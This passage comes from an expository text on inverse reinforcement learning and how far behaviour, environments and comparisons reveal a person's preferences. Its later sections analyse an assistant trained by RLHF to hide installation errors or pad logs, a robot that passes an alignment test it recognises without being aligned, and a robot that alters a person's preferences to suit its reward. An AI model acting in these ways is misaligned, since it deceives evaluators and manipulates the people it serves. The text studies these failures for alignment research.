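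A pair that people would find sensible is probably much longer, because it has to specify how strong each of a person's biases is. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner has to include such details. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so a sensible pair contains decisions that the policy doesn't settle.

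If all this took only 20 extra bits, the prior odds against the sensible pair would be about a million to one. No later observation could change those odds, because both pairs predict the same behaviour. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that such odds make no practical difference when two theories are used only for prediction, since both predict equally well. They matter a great deal for preferences, because a robot meant to help has to act on the reward.

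Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible pairs are long, and their arguments for this are mostly qualitative. Their results about simple pairs also hold only up to a constant that depends on the programming language. A ten-bit difference is tiny compared with a full description of human behaviour, but it amounts to odds of 1,000 to 1. Simplicity could therefore favour Ben's true reward over its negative, though this is not guaranteed.

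Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the explanation that Ben wants nothing, because that explanation runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex would exclude all three explanations in the table, but a learner could still combine them, for instance by using one for half of the states and another for the rest.

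### What else the learner can use

People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a learner with a few of them could work out the rest from data.

Evidence about how a person reaches a decision may also help a learner identify their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob himself, hope to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident play that he has the better hand. Her call fits both rewards, even though they are exact negatives of each other in this situation. But in the first case she estimates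 her chances from the cards, and in the second from Bob's behaviour, so someone who could follow her reasoning could tell which reward she has. They would have to know what each step in her brain represented, which is hard to work out.

Even a modest assumption about behaviour can rule out opposite preferences. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume only an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses compared with the best possible behaviour. Suppose the robot scales Ben's values for bread and the park so that they add up to 1, and sees him go to the bakery on 95 percent of mornings. It also knows that he loses at most 0.1 a morning on average. If he preferred the park by an amount d, he would lose an average of 0.95d a morning, so d can't be more than about 0.105. The robot can therefore rule out a strong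 preference for the park without knowing why Ben sometimes errs.

The limit has to be correct, though. On this scale, Ben's true preference for bread is 0.43, and his occasional mornings in the park lose 0.021 on average. If the robot set the limit at 0.01, it would rule out any preference for bread above 0.2, including Ben's true one. A constant reward still fits under any limit.

Kim and colleagues also prove that several flawed demonstrators can together rule out every reward under which the best behaviour would do badly, even if none of them comes close to that behaviour. This holds as long as each such reward conflicts with at least one demonstrator's limit.

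A learner could instead try to estimate the planner from data. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tested this in 2019, learning the planner and the reward in separate steps, and found significant practical difficulties.

### When a wrong behaviour model does no harm

No simple model of human behaviour is completely right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which errors in the learner's assumed model are harmless. Let f be the assumed model and g the demonstrator's actual behaviour, each mapping a reward to a policy. If the true reward is R, the learner sees g(R) and adopts some reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). The error is harmless if R′ is always equivalent to R for the learner's purpose.

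Two further conditions apply. The learner must arrive at an equivalent reward when its model is correct, and the demonstrator must never follow a policy that the model treats as impossible. Given the first of these, Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong model is harmless exactly when

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every R,

where t is a change to the reward that always keeps it equivalent. In other words, the real demonstrator has to behave as the assumed one would with an equivalent reward.

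Suppose the learner assumes β = 1, but the demonstrator has β = 0.5. A demonstrator with payoffs of 3 and 1 then behaves as the model predicts for payoffs of 1.5 and 0.5. Halving every payoff doesn't change how policies rank, so the error is harmless to a learner that only needs the ranking.

Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The stricter one requires two rewards to rank all policies in the same order, and the other requires only that they have the same optimal policies. Suppose Anna is alert in the morning, with β = 1, and tired in the evening, with β = 0.1. Making the right choice is worth 2 to her in the morning and 3 in the evening. A learner that assumes β = 1 all day will infer values of 2 and 0.3. It still identifies the option she prefers each time, so its optimal policy is correct. But if it can help her with only one of the two choices, it will help with the morning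 one, which matters less to her.

A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality treats the demonstrator's most common action in each state as the best one. If every action occurs sometimes and there are no ties, the learner finds an optimal policy whenever the most common action in each state is in fact the best. Random slips rarely make a worse action the most common one, but habits and temptations can. If Ben means to go to bed early but stays up on most nights, the learner will conclude that he prefers staying up.

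These standards only distinguish equivalent rewards from all others. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) instead use their ranking-based distance between rewards, which runs from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite ones. A model is robust to within ε if the learner's reward is never further than ε from the true reward. They conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the learner's reward.

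Some of these large errors matter little in practice, because the distance compares how rewards rank policies and ignores how much better one policy is than another. If one option is better than another by just 0.001, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks it 50.025 percent of the time. A slight habit that lowered this to 49.98 percent would lead the learner to infer the opposite preference, which is at the largest possible distance from the true one, but acting on that mistake would lose only 0.001.

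An error in the discount factor can be more serious. Anna's hourly choice between home and the café shows why. Her true discount factor is 0.9 and β = 1, but the learner thinks that her discount factor is 0.89. Many rewards then fit her behaviour exactly, and one of them is:

| Hourly decision | Reward that fits with a discount factor of 0.89 |
|---|---|
| Stay at home | −0.8 |
| Go from home to the café | 89 |
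| Stay in the café | −11 |
| Go from the café to home | −103.8 |

With a discount factor of 0.89, going to the café and staying there is worth 89 − 0.89 × 100 = 0, which is better than staying at home. With the correct factor of 0.9, the same plan is worth 89 − 0.9 × 110 = −10, while staying at home forever is worth −8. A robot that adopted this reward and planned with the correct discount factor would keep Anna at home, although she prefers the café.

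The robot would have avoided this if it had planned with the same wrong factor or chosen a reward with smaller numbers. Planning with the same wrong factor works only because the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate find that slight errors in the transition probabilities can be just as damaging. They also cite experiments with a range of biases from psychology, in which wrong models of behaviour could lead to large errors in the reward, but better models reduced those errors.

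### When the true preference is missing

Skalse and Abate's definitions assume that the true reward is among those the learner considers. If two of these rewards predict the same behaviour, the learner's odds between them never change, so it remains uncertain and has a reason to ask. If the true reward isn't among them, the learner can become certain of a false one.

Suppose Clara moves into Anna and Ben's building. She values bread at 10 and a morning in the park at 7, and with β = 0.5 she goes to the park on about 18 percent of mornings. The robot has only met Anna and Ben, so it considers only θ = 0 and θ = 4. It starts with even odds, and each morning multiplies the odds in favour of θ = 4 by about 1.4 on average. After 30 mornings they reach roughly 16,000 to 1. When the bakery closes, the robot sends Clara to the one across town, a trip worth 5, although she values the park at 7.

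More mornings will only make the robot more confident in θ = 4, because it predicts Clara's behaviour better than the one alternative the robot considers. The posterior compares the candidates with each other and doesn't show whether any of them fits well. The robot would notice the problem if it compared its predictions with the record, because it should expect one or two park mornings in 30 and would see five or six. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Milli and colleagues (2017) on the danger that a robot with a wrong model of a person's reward may make disastrous decisions with high confidence.

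A learner can make a similar mistake about the options a person had. If the park gates are locked until nine, Ben's walking past them at eight is not evidence about whether he likes the park. A robot that assumes the gates are open will treat each such walk as evidence that he doesn't. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that such errors can be catastrophic.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

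A person who is still learning what they like makes mistakes that depend on their experience. Chan and colleagues, whose robot could infer payoffs from a person's requests for slot-machine arms, also give conditions under which a robot can help such a person in the long run. They call the person and robot consistent if their average loss per round, compared with always pulling the best arm, shrinks to zero.

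If the person already knows which arm is best and asks for it more often than any other, the robot can simply pull the arm requested most, and the expected total loss stays finite however long they play. A person who has to learn from payoffs can't guarantee this even under ideal conditions, because on some problems any learner's expected loss grows at least logarithmically with time.

The same robot can fail with a person who is still learning his own preferences. Suppose Ben's old bakery satisfies him 50 percent of the time and a new one would satisfy him 70 percent of the time. He always asks for the bakery with the better record so far, and the robot fetches from the one he has requested most, breaking ties in favor of his latest request. He tries the new bakery first. If the first loaf is bad, which happens 30 percent of the time, he goes back to the old bakery and never asks for the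 new one again. From then on, the pair loses an average of 0.2 satisfying loaves a morning, and Ben's requests look like those of someone who prefers the old bakery.

Chan and colleagues prove that a different robot can avoid this trap if the person requests the arm with the best record more often than any other. The robot never sees a payoff. On scheduled rounds, which become rarer over time, it ignores the request and pulls each arm in turn. Every arm gets an unlimited number of trials, so the person's records approach the true averages and the person eventually requests the best arm most often. On all other rounds, the robot pulls the most requested arm.

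There is also a limit on how well the robot can do with uninformative requests. If it picks a wrong arm with probability at most f, the requests must have conveyed at least

(1 − f) log₂ N − 1

bits about which of the N arms is best. With 16 arms and an error rate of 10 percent, that is 2.6 bits.

In simulations with four arms, Chan and colleagues compared robots with right and wrong ideas about how a person learns. The table shows the average change in total payoff over 50 rounds, compared with the person playing alone:

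| How the person chooses | Robot with the right model | Robot that assumes the person knows the best arm | Robot that assumes the first strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best record so far, with occasional random tries | +2.13 | −3.95 | +2.13 |
| Same arm after a payoff, another after a blank | +3.75 | −1.97 | +0.94 |
| Each arm as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| Best record plus a bonus for uncertainty, with noise | +2.43 | +1.28 | +1.76 |
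| A near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |

Even the right model didn't help with the near-optimal strategy, because that strategy left little room for improvement and the robot's training was only approximate. For the other four strategies, the robot that assumed the first strategy always helped, whereas the one that assumed an expert usually did harm. Other wrong models of learning were less reliable, and only a robot with the right model helped a person who used the first strategy. After only five requests, assuming expertise gave a worse estimate of the payoffs than the uniform prior for three of the five strategies. All of these people were simulated, and Chan and colleagues call for research into how real people learn.

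### What a learner's mistakes reveal

If the robot has a good model of how a person learns, early mistakes can be more informative than expert behaviour. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) shows this with two actions, one of which usually leads to an apple and the other to a banana. Suppose a machine has a button for each fruit, but the buttons don't affect which fruit comes out. Someone who knows this presses them at random, so their choices reveal nothing about their preferences. Someone who doesn't know it tends to press the same button again after getting the fruit they like and to switch after getting the other. If they value the fruits at 1 and −1, take the first result at face value and have β = 2, they repeat a successful choice 88 percent of the time. A single repeat after an apple then multiplies the odds that they prefer apples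 by about 7.

Watching a demonstrator learn can also reveal differences that potential shaping hides once her behaviour has settled. In the café example, Anna's original and shaped rewards lead to the same choices once she knows the consequences. If she is new to the area and judges each action at home only by the immediate reward she got from trying it once, she chooses as she would in the last hour before a deadline. She usually stays under the original rewards and almost always leaves under the shaped ones. The difference disappears as she learns what the café is worth in the long run.

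Giles and Chan tested this in a small simulated environment with four candidate rewards that a settled demonstrator could not distinguish. After 500 demonstrations from a learner with β = 5, the robot was almost certain of the true reward, while 500 from a settled demonstrator taught it nothing. In a more ordinary grid, the learner was more informative at β = 2, when choices were noisier, and the settled demonstrator was more informative at β = 10.

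These gains depend on the robot correctly assuming that the person is learning. In the grid, the robot initially gave each of the 25 possible rewards a probability of 4 percent. When it mistook a learner for a settled demonstrator, or the reverse, the probability of the true reward had barely risen after 181 demonstrations. When it correctly assumed that the person was learning but had the details of how they learned wrong, its inferences were still good in most cases.

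### Guarantees for observing a learner

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can learn about a person's preferences without knowing exactly how the person learns. It first assumes only that the person has no regret in the long run, meaning that the person's average loss per step, compared with the best behaviour, shrinks to zero.

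This is enough to find the best action. In a repeated choice with rewards between 0 and 1, the observer can assume that the person's last action was the best one and copy it. Its total loss is at most 1 more than the person's. If Ben loses 20 points over 400 mornings while he learns, a robot that copies his previous choice loses at most 21. With several states, the observer copies the person's last action in each state, and the extra loss is at most the number of states.

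Knowing that a demonstrator has no regret isn't enough to find the whole reward. Somebody who picks the first option every time has no regret if that option is worth 1 and the others nothing, but also if all options are equally good. At every step, the observer's prediction will be far from at least one of these rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that no method can guarantee an average error that shrinks to zero. The cause is the same as with perfectly optimal demonstrators, who never show how they would rank the options they reject.

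The observer can learn more if the person is Boltzmann-rational with a known β and their reward estimates approach the true values. The observer treats the frequencies of the person's actions so far as their settled policy and infers the rewards from them. Early actions distort these frequencies, but they make up a shrinking share of the record. If the person's total estimation error grows like the square root of time, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so its average error shrinks to zero.

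The observer must see every action at least once, and the bound on its error is inversely proportional to the frequency of the rarest action. With β = 0.5, once Anna has settled, she goes to the park about a seventh as often as Ben, so the bound is about seven times as large for her.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues list as an open problem whether an observer of such a person can also guarantee a good choice of action. For repeated choices in a single state, their result already implies a weak guarantee. If every estimated reward is within e of the truth, the action with the highest estimated reward is at most 2e worse than the best action. It remains open whether a better method can avoid the dependence on the rarest action.

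### People without a settled preference

A more basic objection is that a person may have no settled θ to discover. These models assume that θ exists and that people who don't know it get closer to it with experience. People have fairly clear preferences in familiar situations, where they know what their words and expectations refer to. In unfamiliar situations, they may have to combine several partial views of what matters, and the result could depend on how they combine them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people judge their own values.

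Whether a robot assumes that people know their true reward affects when it should stop asking about it. Suppose someone tells the robot that they want money, and confirms this when it checks. If the robot assumes that people know their true reward, it can start maximising money. If it assumes that the answer is a simplification, it will ask about cases where the person has money without the things that usually go with it, such as being very rich but friendless and unable to buy anything.

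A learner that assumes a single θ can also become confident in a value that the person never holds. Suppose the park is worth 2 to Ben on half of all mornings and 6 on the other half, depending on what he thinks about first. With β = 0.5, he goes to the park on about 6.9 percent of mornings. A robot that assumes one fixed value will estimate that the park is worth about 4.8 to him. If the bakery closes, the robot will always choose the trip across town, worth 5, although on half of those mornings the park is worth 6 to him.

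The robot may also have a reason to change what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a robot that can make someone behave as if they had a different reward that is very easy to satisfy. Suppose the best outcome is worth 0.5 under the person's original reward. If the robot makes the change, it can achieve an outcome worth 1 under the new reward and 0.498 under the original. If it gives the new reward even a 1 percent chance of being genuine, it expects 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.498 ≈ 0.503, so it prefers to make the change. The person's later actions would then clearly reveal a preference that the robot had created.

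Information completeness can still hold for choices where a person has settled preferences. If Ben reliably prefers bread to the park on ordinary mornings, a robot that only fetches his breakfast can learn this from his actions, even if his preferences are incomplete elsewhere. For other choices, his actions may still separate the parameters of a model that predicts what he will do. That model could describe how his answers vary with his mood or the order of the questions. A robot could learn it accurately, but could not determine from it which of his conflicting answers to act on.

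## Adding information when actions fall short, and checking what was learned

Sometimes a person has a settled preference that their ordinary actions don't reveal. The learner can then watch the person under new conditions or ask them to compare outcomes.

### Choosing new environments

Amin and Singh show that moving the walls of a maze can reveal whether the agent that always heads for x also likes y. In one of their mazes, the agent prefers y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11. If its discount factor is 0.8 and it earns nothing on the way, y must be worth at least a fifth as much as x, because x is 7 steps farther away and 0.8⁷ is about 0.21.

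A learner that can arrange any consequences can measure preferences with lotteries. Suppose the robot wants to know how much Ben values a morning in the park, on a scale where bread is worth 10 to him and a morning at home is worth 0. It offers him a choice between the park and a lottery that gives him bread with probability p and a morning at home otherwise. He takes the lottery when p = 0.5, so the park is worth less than 5. He takes the park when p = 0.25, so it is worth more than 2.5. Each choice halves the remaining range, so six choices locate the value to within 0.08.

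Amin and Singh's algorithm works this way, and it can offer a separate lottery in every state of a single environment. With 100 states, it needs seven environments to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and six more to place all the others to within 1 percent of the gap between the best and worst. The algorithm recovers the reward up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, assuming that the demonstrator is perfectly optimal and that the learner sees what the demonstrator would do in every state.

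Few experimenters have this much control. For a fixed list of environments, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule in which the learner repeatedly picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the largest share of the possible rewards. After about 23 environments (5 × ln 100), this rule comes within one percentage point of the share that the best plan using five environments is certain to rule out. But no plan can separate Anna from Ben if no environment on the list does.

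*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the same problem for noisy demonstrators. It describes its algorithms as the first to choose environments with a guarantee on how many demonstrations the learner needs to infer a reward that works in other environments.

### When two environments are enough

With a noisy demonstrator, two environments can be enough. In the formula that Cao and colleagues derived for the rewards that fit a policy, the only unknown is the value V of each state. If the learner sees the same preferences at work in two environments, it has two formulas for the same reward, and they must agree:

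(1/β) log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] = (1/β) log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)].

With n states and k actions, there are nk such equations for 2n unknown values. The number of independent equations, called the rank, is at most 2n − 1, because adding a constant to every reward never changes behaviour. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) proves that the learner can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. Cao and colleagues had already found an equivalent condition, but it is harder to check.

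Suppose the robot watches Anna choose between home and the café with a discount factor of 0.9, and again with a discount factor of 0.4. The second factor need not mean that her character has changed. If there is a 5/9 chance each hour that her day will end, and she doesn't care where she is when it does, she should discount the future by 0.9 × 4/9 = 0.4. Each of her four possible moves gives one equation, with these coefficients:

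| Hourly decision | V₁(home) | V₁(café) | V₂(home) | V₂(café) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0.1 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Stay in the café | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Go from home to the café | 1 | −0.9 | −1 | 0.4 |
| Go from the café to home | −0.9 | 1 | 0.4 | −1 |

The two rows for staying add up to the same numbers as the two rows for moving, so one row is redundant. The other three are independent, so the rank is 3. This equals 2n − 1 for two states, so the condition holds.

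Anna's behaviour shows the same thing. With a discount factor of 0.9, her original rewards and the shaped ones from the earlier example lead to the same choices. With a factor of 0.4 and β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational Anna stays at home 58 percent of the time under the original rewards but less than 1 percent under the shaped ones.

Now suppose the two states are dry and wet mornings, and Anna chooses between the bakery and the park each morning. Her choice has no effect on tomorrow's weather, so the rows for the park are identical to the rows for the bakery. Only two of the four rows are independent, and the condition fails. The robot can't find out how much Anna enjoys dry weather for its own sake, even by watching her in a town with a different climate, because an extra 5 points on every dry morning would never change what she does.

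Rolland and colleagues prove in general that no number of environments can identify the reward up to a constant if some part of the state changes independently of both the person's actions and the rest of the state. The weather and stock market movements are examples.

This ambiguity is often harmless. The robot can still plan Anna's breakfast in any climate, although it couldn't tell her whether to move somewhere drier. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank condition for such cases. The observed environments are enough to plan optimally in a new one exactly when watching the demonstrator there too would reveal nothing more about the reward. They tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent. The reward never became identifiable, but after watching four demonstrators in different wind patterns, the learner could plan optimally for any other pattern.

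A learner can also identify more of the reward by making stronger assumptions about it. In a model of a firm whose productivity varies randomly, Rolland and colleagues could not identify an unrestricted reward. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, they recovered it exactly. None of these features rewards high productivity in itself, so the assumption ruled out the ambiguity that behaviour could not resolve.

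Even when the rank condition holds, the answer can be very sensitive to error. Discount factors of 0.9 and 0.4 satisfy the condition, and so do 0.9 and 0.89. Suppose β = 1 and the robot solves the equations for staying in each place and for leaving home. If it overestimates by 1 percent how often Anna stays in the café in one of the two records, it misjudges the value of being in the café rather than at home. The error is 0.008 with factors of 0.9 and 0.4, but 0.89 with factors of 0.9 and 0.89. Cao and colleagues warn that a reliable answer often requires equations that are far from redundant. Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin for checking the condition when the learner has only estimated the transition probabilities.

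### Taking a reward somewhere new

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* explains that in a single environment, the learner can find out about the weights only from feature differences between paths that are possible there. If every muddy street in Anna's neighbourhood also has a barking dog, her choices show how much she dislikes the two together, but not each one separately. In a neighbourhood where some streets have only mud and others only dogs, the robot can learn both weights, which will also work in the first neighbourhood.

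Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that sees demonstrations in one environment, such as a test track, and has to act in another, such as city streets. The demonstrations leave some numbers in the reward undetermined, so they fix these with an anchor, an assumed average reward in each state. They then solve the equations for both environments together, instead of following the obvious procedure of estimating the reward first and then planning with it. This greatly reduces the effect of one kind of small error in the first step. Results from a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with their analysis.

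With unlimited data, however, the two procedures reach the same answer. If the anchor is wrong, solving the equations together won't correct it.

### When another player is part of the environment

A person's choices may also depend on what somebody else does. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, consider a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds to it. One of their examples is a ranger trying to learn what poachers want.

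Suppose a reserve has a northern and a southern half. A poacher gains x in the north or y in the south if the ranger is in the other half, and nothing if the ranger is in the same half. If the ranger patrols each half equally often, the poacher can expect to gain x/2 in the north and y/2 in the south. The poacher's choices then reveal only x − y, so gains of 6 and 4 look the same as gains of 12 and 10. But to keep a nearly rational poacher's expected gain low, the ranger should patrol the north 60 percent of the time in the first case and 55 percent in the second.

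Switching to a different fixed patrol leaves other cases indistinguishable. If the ranger is in the north 60 percent of the time, the poacher's choices reveal 0.4x − 0.6y. This separates the two cases above, but gains of 12 and 10 now look the same as gains of 3 and 4. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games this happens whichever fixed policy the leader chooses, so even unlimited observations can't guarantee a good result.

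Using several policies solves this problem. Responses to both patrols give the ranger two equations, enough to solve for x and y. Bergerault and colleagues' algorithm chooses each new policy based on how informative the response is likely to be. After a warm-up phase, the leader's loss from imperfect knowledge shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of further responses. On the hardest games, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

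On a realistic anti-poaching benchmark, the algorithm did about as well as the alternatives or better. It assumes that poachers respond to each patrol according to their immediate interests, but poachers who knew the ranger was learning from them might mislead her on purpose.

### Asking for comparisons

A perfectly optimal person's actions don't show how they rank the options they reject, but their answer to a question can. Suppose the robot asks Anna and Ben whether they would rather spend a morning in the park or at home, and home is worth 0 to both. If their answers are as noisy as their actions (β = 0.5), Ben picks the park 88 percent of the time and Anna 50 percent. On average, the robot needs about 9 of Ben's answers to reach odds of 20 to 1 that he has his own preferences rather than Anna's, compared with about 57 of his ordinary mornings.

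Comparisons between longer sequences can also show how strong a preference is, even if Ben never makes a mistake. He prefers one morning with bread and one at home (10 points) to two mornings in the park (8 points), so a morning in the park is worth less than 5 points. He prefers three mornings in the park (12 points) to one with bread and two at home (10 points), so a morning in the park is worth more than 3.33 points. Longer sequences narrow this range further.

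With a noisy evaluator, the learner can infer the strength of a preference from how often the evaluator chooses each option. Ben's 88 percent corresponds to odds of about e² to 1, and dividing the logarithm of the odds by β gives 2/0.5 = 4 points. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the general result in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, crediting it to Skalse and colleagues. If a Boltzmann-rational evaluator sees everything that happens and compares all pairs of complete trajectories, the choice frequencies determine every trajectory's total reward up to one shared constant, which is enough to find the best policy.

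Short comparisons can even expose potential shaping. Under Anna's original rewards, an hour in the café is worth 1 point more than an hour at home, while under the shaped rewards the two are equal. If β = 1, she chooses the café 73 percent of the time under the original rewards and 50 percent under the shaped ones. Shaping stays hidden if both sequences have the same length, start and end, because it then adds the same amount to each, which also leaves their ranking unchanged.

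These results still need a model of behaviour, now of how people answer questions instead of how they act. If Ben says he likes the park because that answer sounds healthier than saying he likes staying in, the robot will overestimate θ.

### Judging what one can only partly see

Comparisons also depend on what the evaluator can see. Lang and colleagues study this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models in which a learner infers a reward from people's comparisons. In one of their examples, an AI assistant can install software and hide error messages, while the evaluator sees only a log. If the log shows nothing about the installation, the assistant may have failed and hidden the errors, or it may never have tried. An evaluator who thinks hidden errors are unlikely will rate that log above one that shows a failure.

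A learner that assumes the evaluator saw everything will then train the assistant to hide errors. Conversely, if evaluators distrust a silent log after a successful installation, the assistant can learn to fill the log with detail they would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that if what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, and this kind of training produces a suboptimal policy that looks better to her than an optimal one, that policy must show at least one of the two failures.

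The learner could instead take account of what the evaluator sees and believes, but this may not be enough. Suppose that whenever she sees a successful installation, she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the assistant left error messages on and a 10 percent chance that it turned them off. Her comparisons depend only on the average value of the two possibilities:

| | Messages on | Messages off | Average |
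|---|---|---|---|
| Her true values | 5 | 3 | 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.8 |
| Other values that fit | 4 | 12 | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 12 = 4.8 |

Each comparison has the same probability under both rows, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them. An assistant that adopted the second row would turn the messages off. In general, a change to the total rewards leaves the evaluator's choices the same if, for everything she might see, the change averages to zero under her beliefs. Lang and colleagues use "ambiguity" to mean the set of such changes that some reward function could produce. Unlike the effects of potential shaping, these changes can alter which policy is best.

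Sometimes there is no ambiguity. In the example with the overfull log, no assignment of rewards to individual states could produce such a change, so comparisons determine the total rewards up to a constant. Lang and colleagues also prove that in such cases, small errors in the learner's model of her beliefs cause only small errors in the result.

They tested both methods in four simulated settings. The standard method chose the wrong policy in all four. The method that accounted for the evaluator's limited view chose the right one in three, but they attributed one of these successes to luck because the ambiguity remained. In the simulations, this method was given the evaluator's exact beliefs, which would be hard to determine for a real person.

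If the evaluator sometimes saw the full record, she could compare the two kinds of successful installation directly. Her answers would then separate 5 and 3 from 4 and 12, which more comparisons without the full record can't do. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few such expensive evaluations with many cheap ones. They also suggest letting people question the system about what it did, but nobody yet knows how to ensure its answers are reliable.

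### Why confidence is not proof

After collecting all this evidence, a learner may have a very narrow posterior and still be wrong. Comparing the posterior with the prior would show whether it is narrow only because the prior already was. But it wouldn't show whether the true preference was missing from the candidates, as Clara's was.

Checking the learner's predictions against behaviour it hasn't seen can expose a missing candidate. But new behaviour from the same environment can't separate preferences that lead to the same actions there, such as Anna's original and shaped rewards. To tell those apart, the robot needs a case where they lead to different actions, such as her last hour before a deadline.

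### Testing a robot's values

*Value Alignment Verification* describes how to build a short test that any robot can take. A robot counts as exactly aligned in an environment if every policy that is optimal under its reward is also optimal under the human's reward.

The basic version assumes the tester knows her own reward. She derives inequalities on the weights in the same way as SCOT, the algorithm for selecting demonstrations, except that she requires each optimal action to be strictly better than each worse one. She then removes the redundant inequalities and uses the rest as the test.

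Take Anna's four forks again, where s is the weight on a step and m the weight on a muddy square. The farm's and the mill's constraints become m < 2s and m > 4s, and the other two follow from them. Two questions are therefore enough:

- Would you rather cross one muddy square or walk two extra steps?
- Would you rather cross one muddy square or walk four extra steps?

A robot that answers "two extra steps" and "one muddy square" will choose correctly at all four forks. A robot with weights of zero has no preference either way, so it fails the test. The test therefore rules out constant rewards, which would otherwise fit any behaviour.

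Passing the test proves that the robot is aligned, but an aligned robot can fail if the human is indifferent between good options. Suppose Ben likes rolls and croissants equally and prefers both to porridge. A robot that ranks rolls first, porridge second and croissants last will always bring him rolls, so it is aligned. It still fails a test on whether croissants are better than porridge.

The tester can also query the robot for its weights, the rewards of individual states, or the values it assigns to states and actions. With k features, the rewards of at most k states are enough to work out the weights. But if she can only see what the robot does, no test can prove exact alignment, because a robot that values a good and a bad action equally may take the good one during the test and the bad one later.

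For such robots, the paper compares three ways of choosing which states to test. On random grids, testing along the paths chosen by SCOT was the most accurate. Testing the states behind the non-redundant inequalities needed fewer questions but passed more misaligned robots.

A person who can't write down their reward can instead answer comparison questions, and an algorithm builds the test from their answers. In a driving simulation with answers from a simulated person, the best tests judged every robot correctly, and one of them used only 6 of the 100 questions that the simulated person had answered. With real people's answers, a pilot test was 72 percent accurate.

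Passing a test in one environment doesn't prove that a robot will choose correctly in others. For example, the robot that put Anna's limit at 2.2 extra steps per muddy square passes the two-question test, but it chose wrongly at a new fork. The paper proves that two specially built environments can be enough to check approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and reward, if the tester can build any environment and see the robot's whole policy in each.

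With lotteries, checking can take fewer questions than learning. A robot that didn't know how much Ben likes the park needed six choices to find out. Ben needs only two questions to check a robot that already agrees with him about bread and staying at home. He can ask it to choose for him between the park and a lottery worth 3.9, then between the park and a lottery worth 4.1. If it picks the park the first time and the lottery the second, it values the park between 3.9 and 4.1.

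All the exact guarantees assume that the robot acts on the same reward during the test and afterwards. A robot that recognised the test could give the right answers without being aligned. Most of the tests also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the human and the robot share. Finally, a test checks the robot only against the reward used to build it, so if the tester uses the same mistaken estimate that the robot learned, the robot will pass.

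### A checklist

1. Decide what the learner needs to know: the preference itself, the best policy for one task, or only enough for its next decision.
2. List the candidate preferences, including unlikely ones that would be costly to miss, and state the behaviour model.
3. Find the pairs of candidates that call for different decisions, and check whether ordinary behaviour has different probabilities under each. If there are records from several environments and the demonstrator is noisy, use the rank condition.
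4. Estimate how many demonstrations each distinction would take. If the answer is decades, treat the pair as unseparated.
5. For each unseparated pair, look for the cheapest evidence that would separate it, such as a deliberate demonstration, a new environment or a comparison. Make sure that the learner will interpret a demonstration as the teacher intends, and that an evaluator can see what matters.
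6. If nothing available separates a pair, keep both candidates and avoid actions that would be very bad under either.
7. After learning, compare the posterior with the prior, and the learner's predictions with behaviour that it hasn't seen.
8. Test the learner on choices where the remaining candidates disagree, in the environments where it will act. Take the correct answers from the person, not from the reward that the learner inferred.
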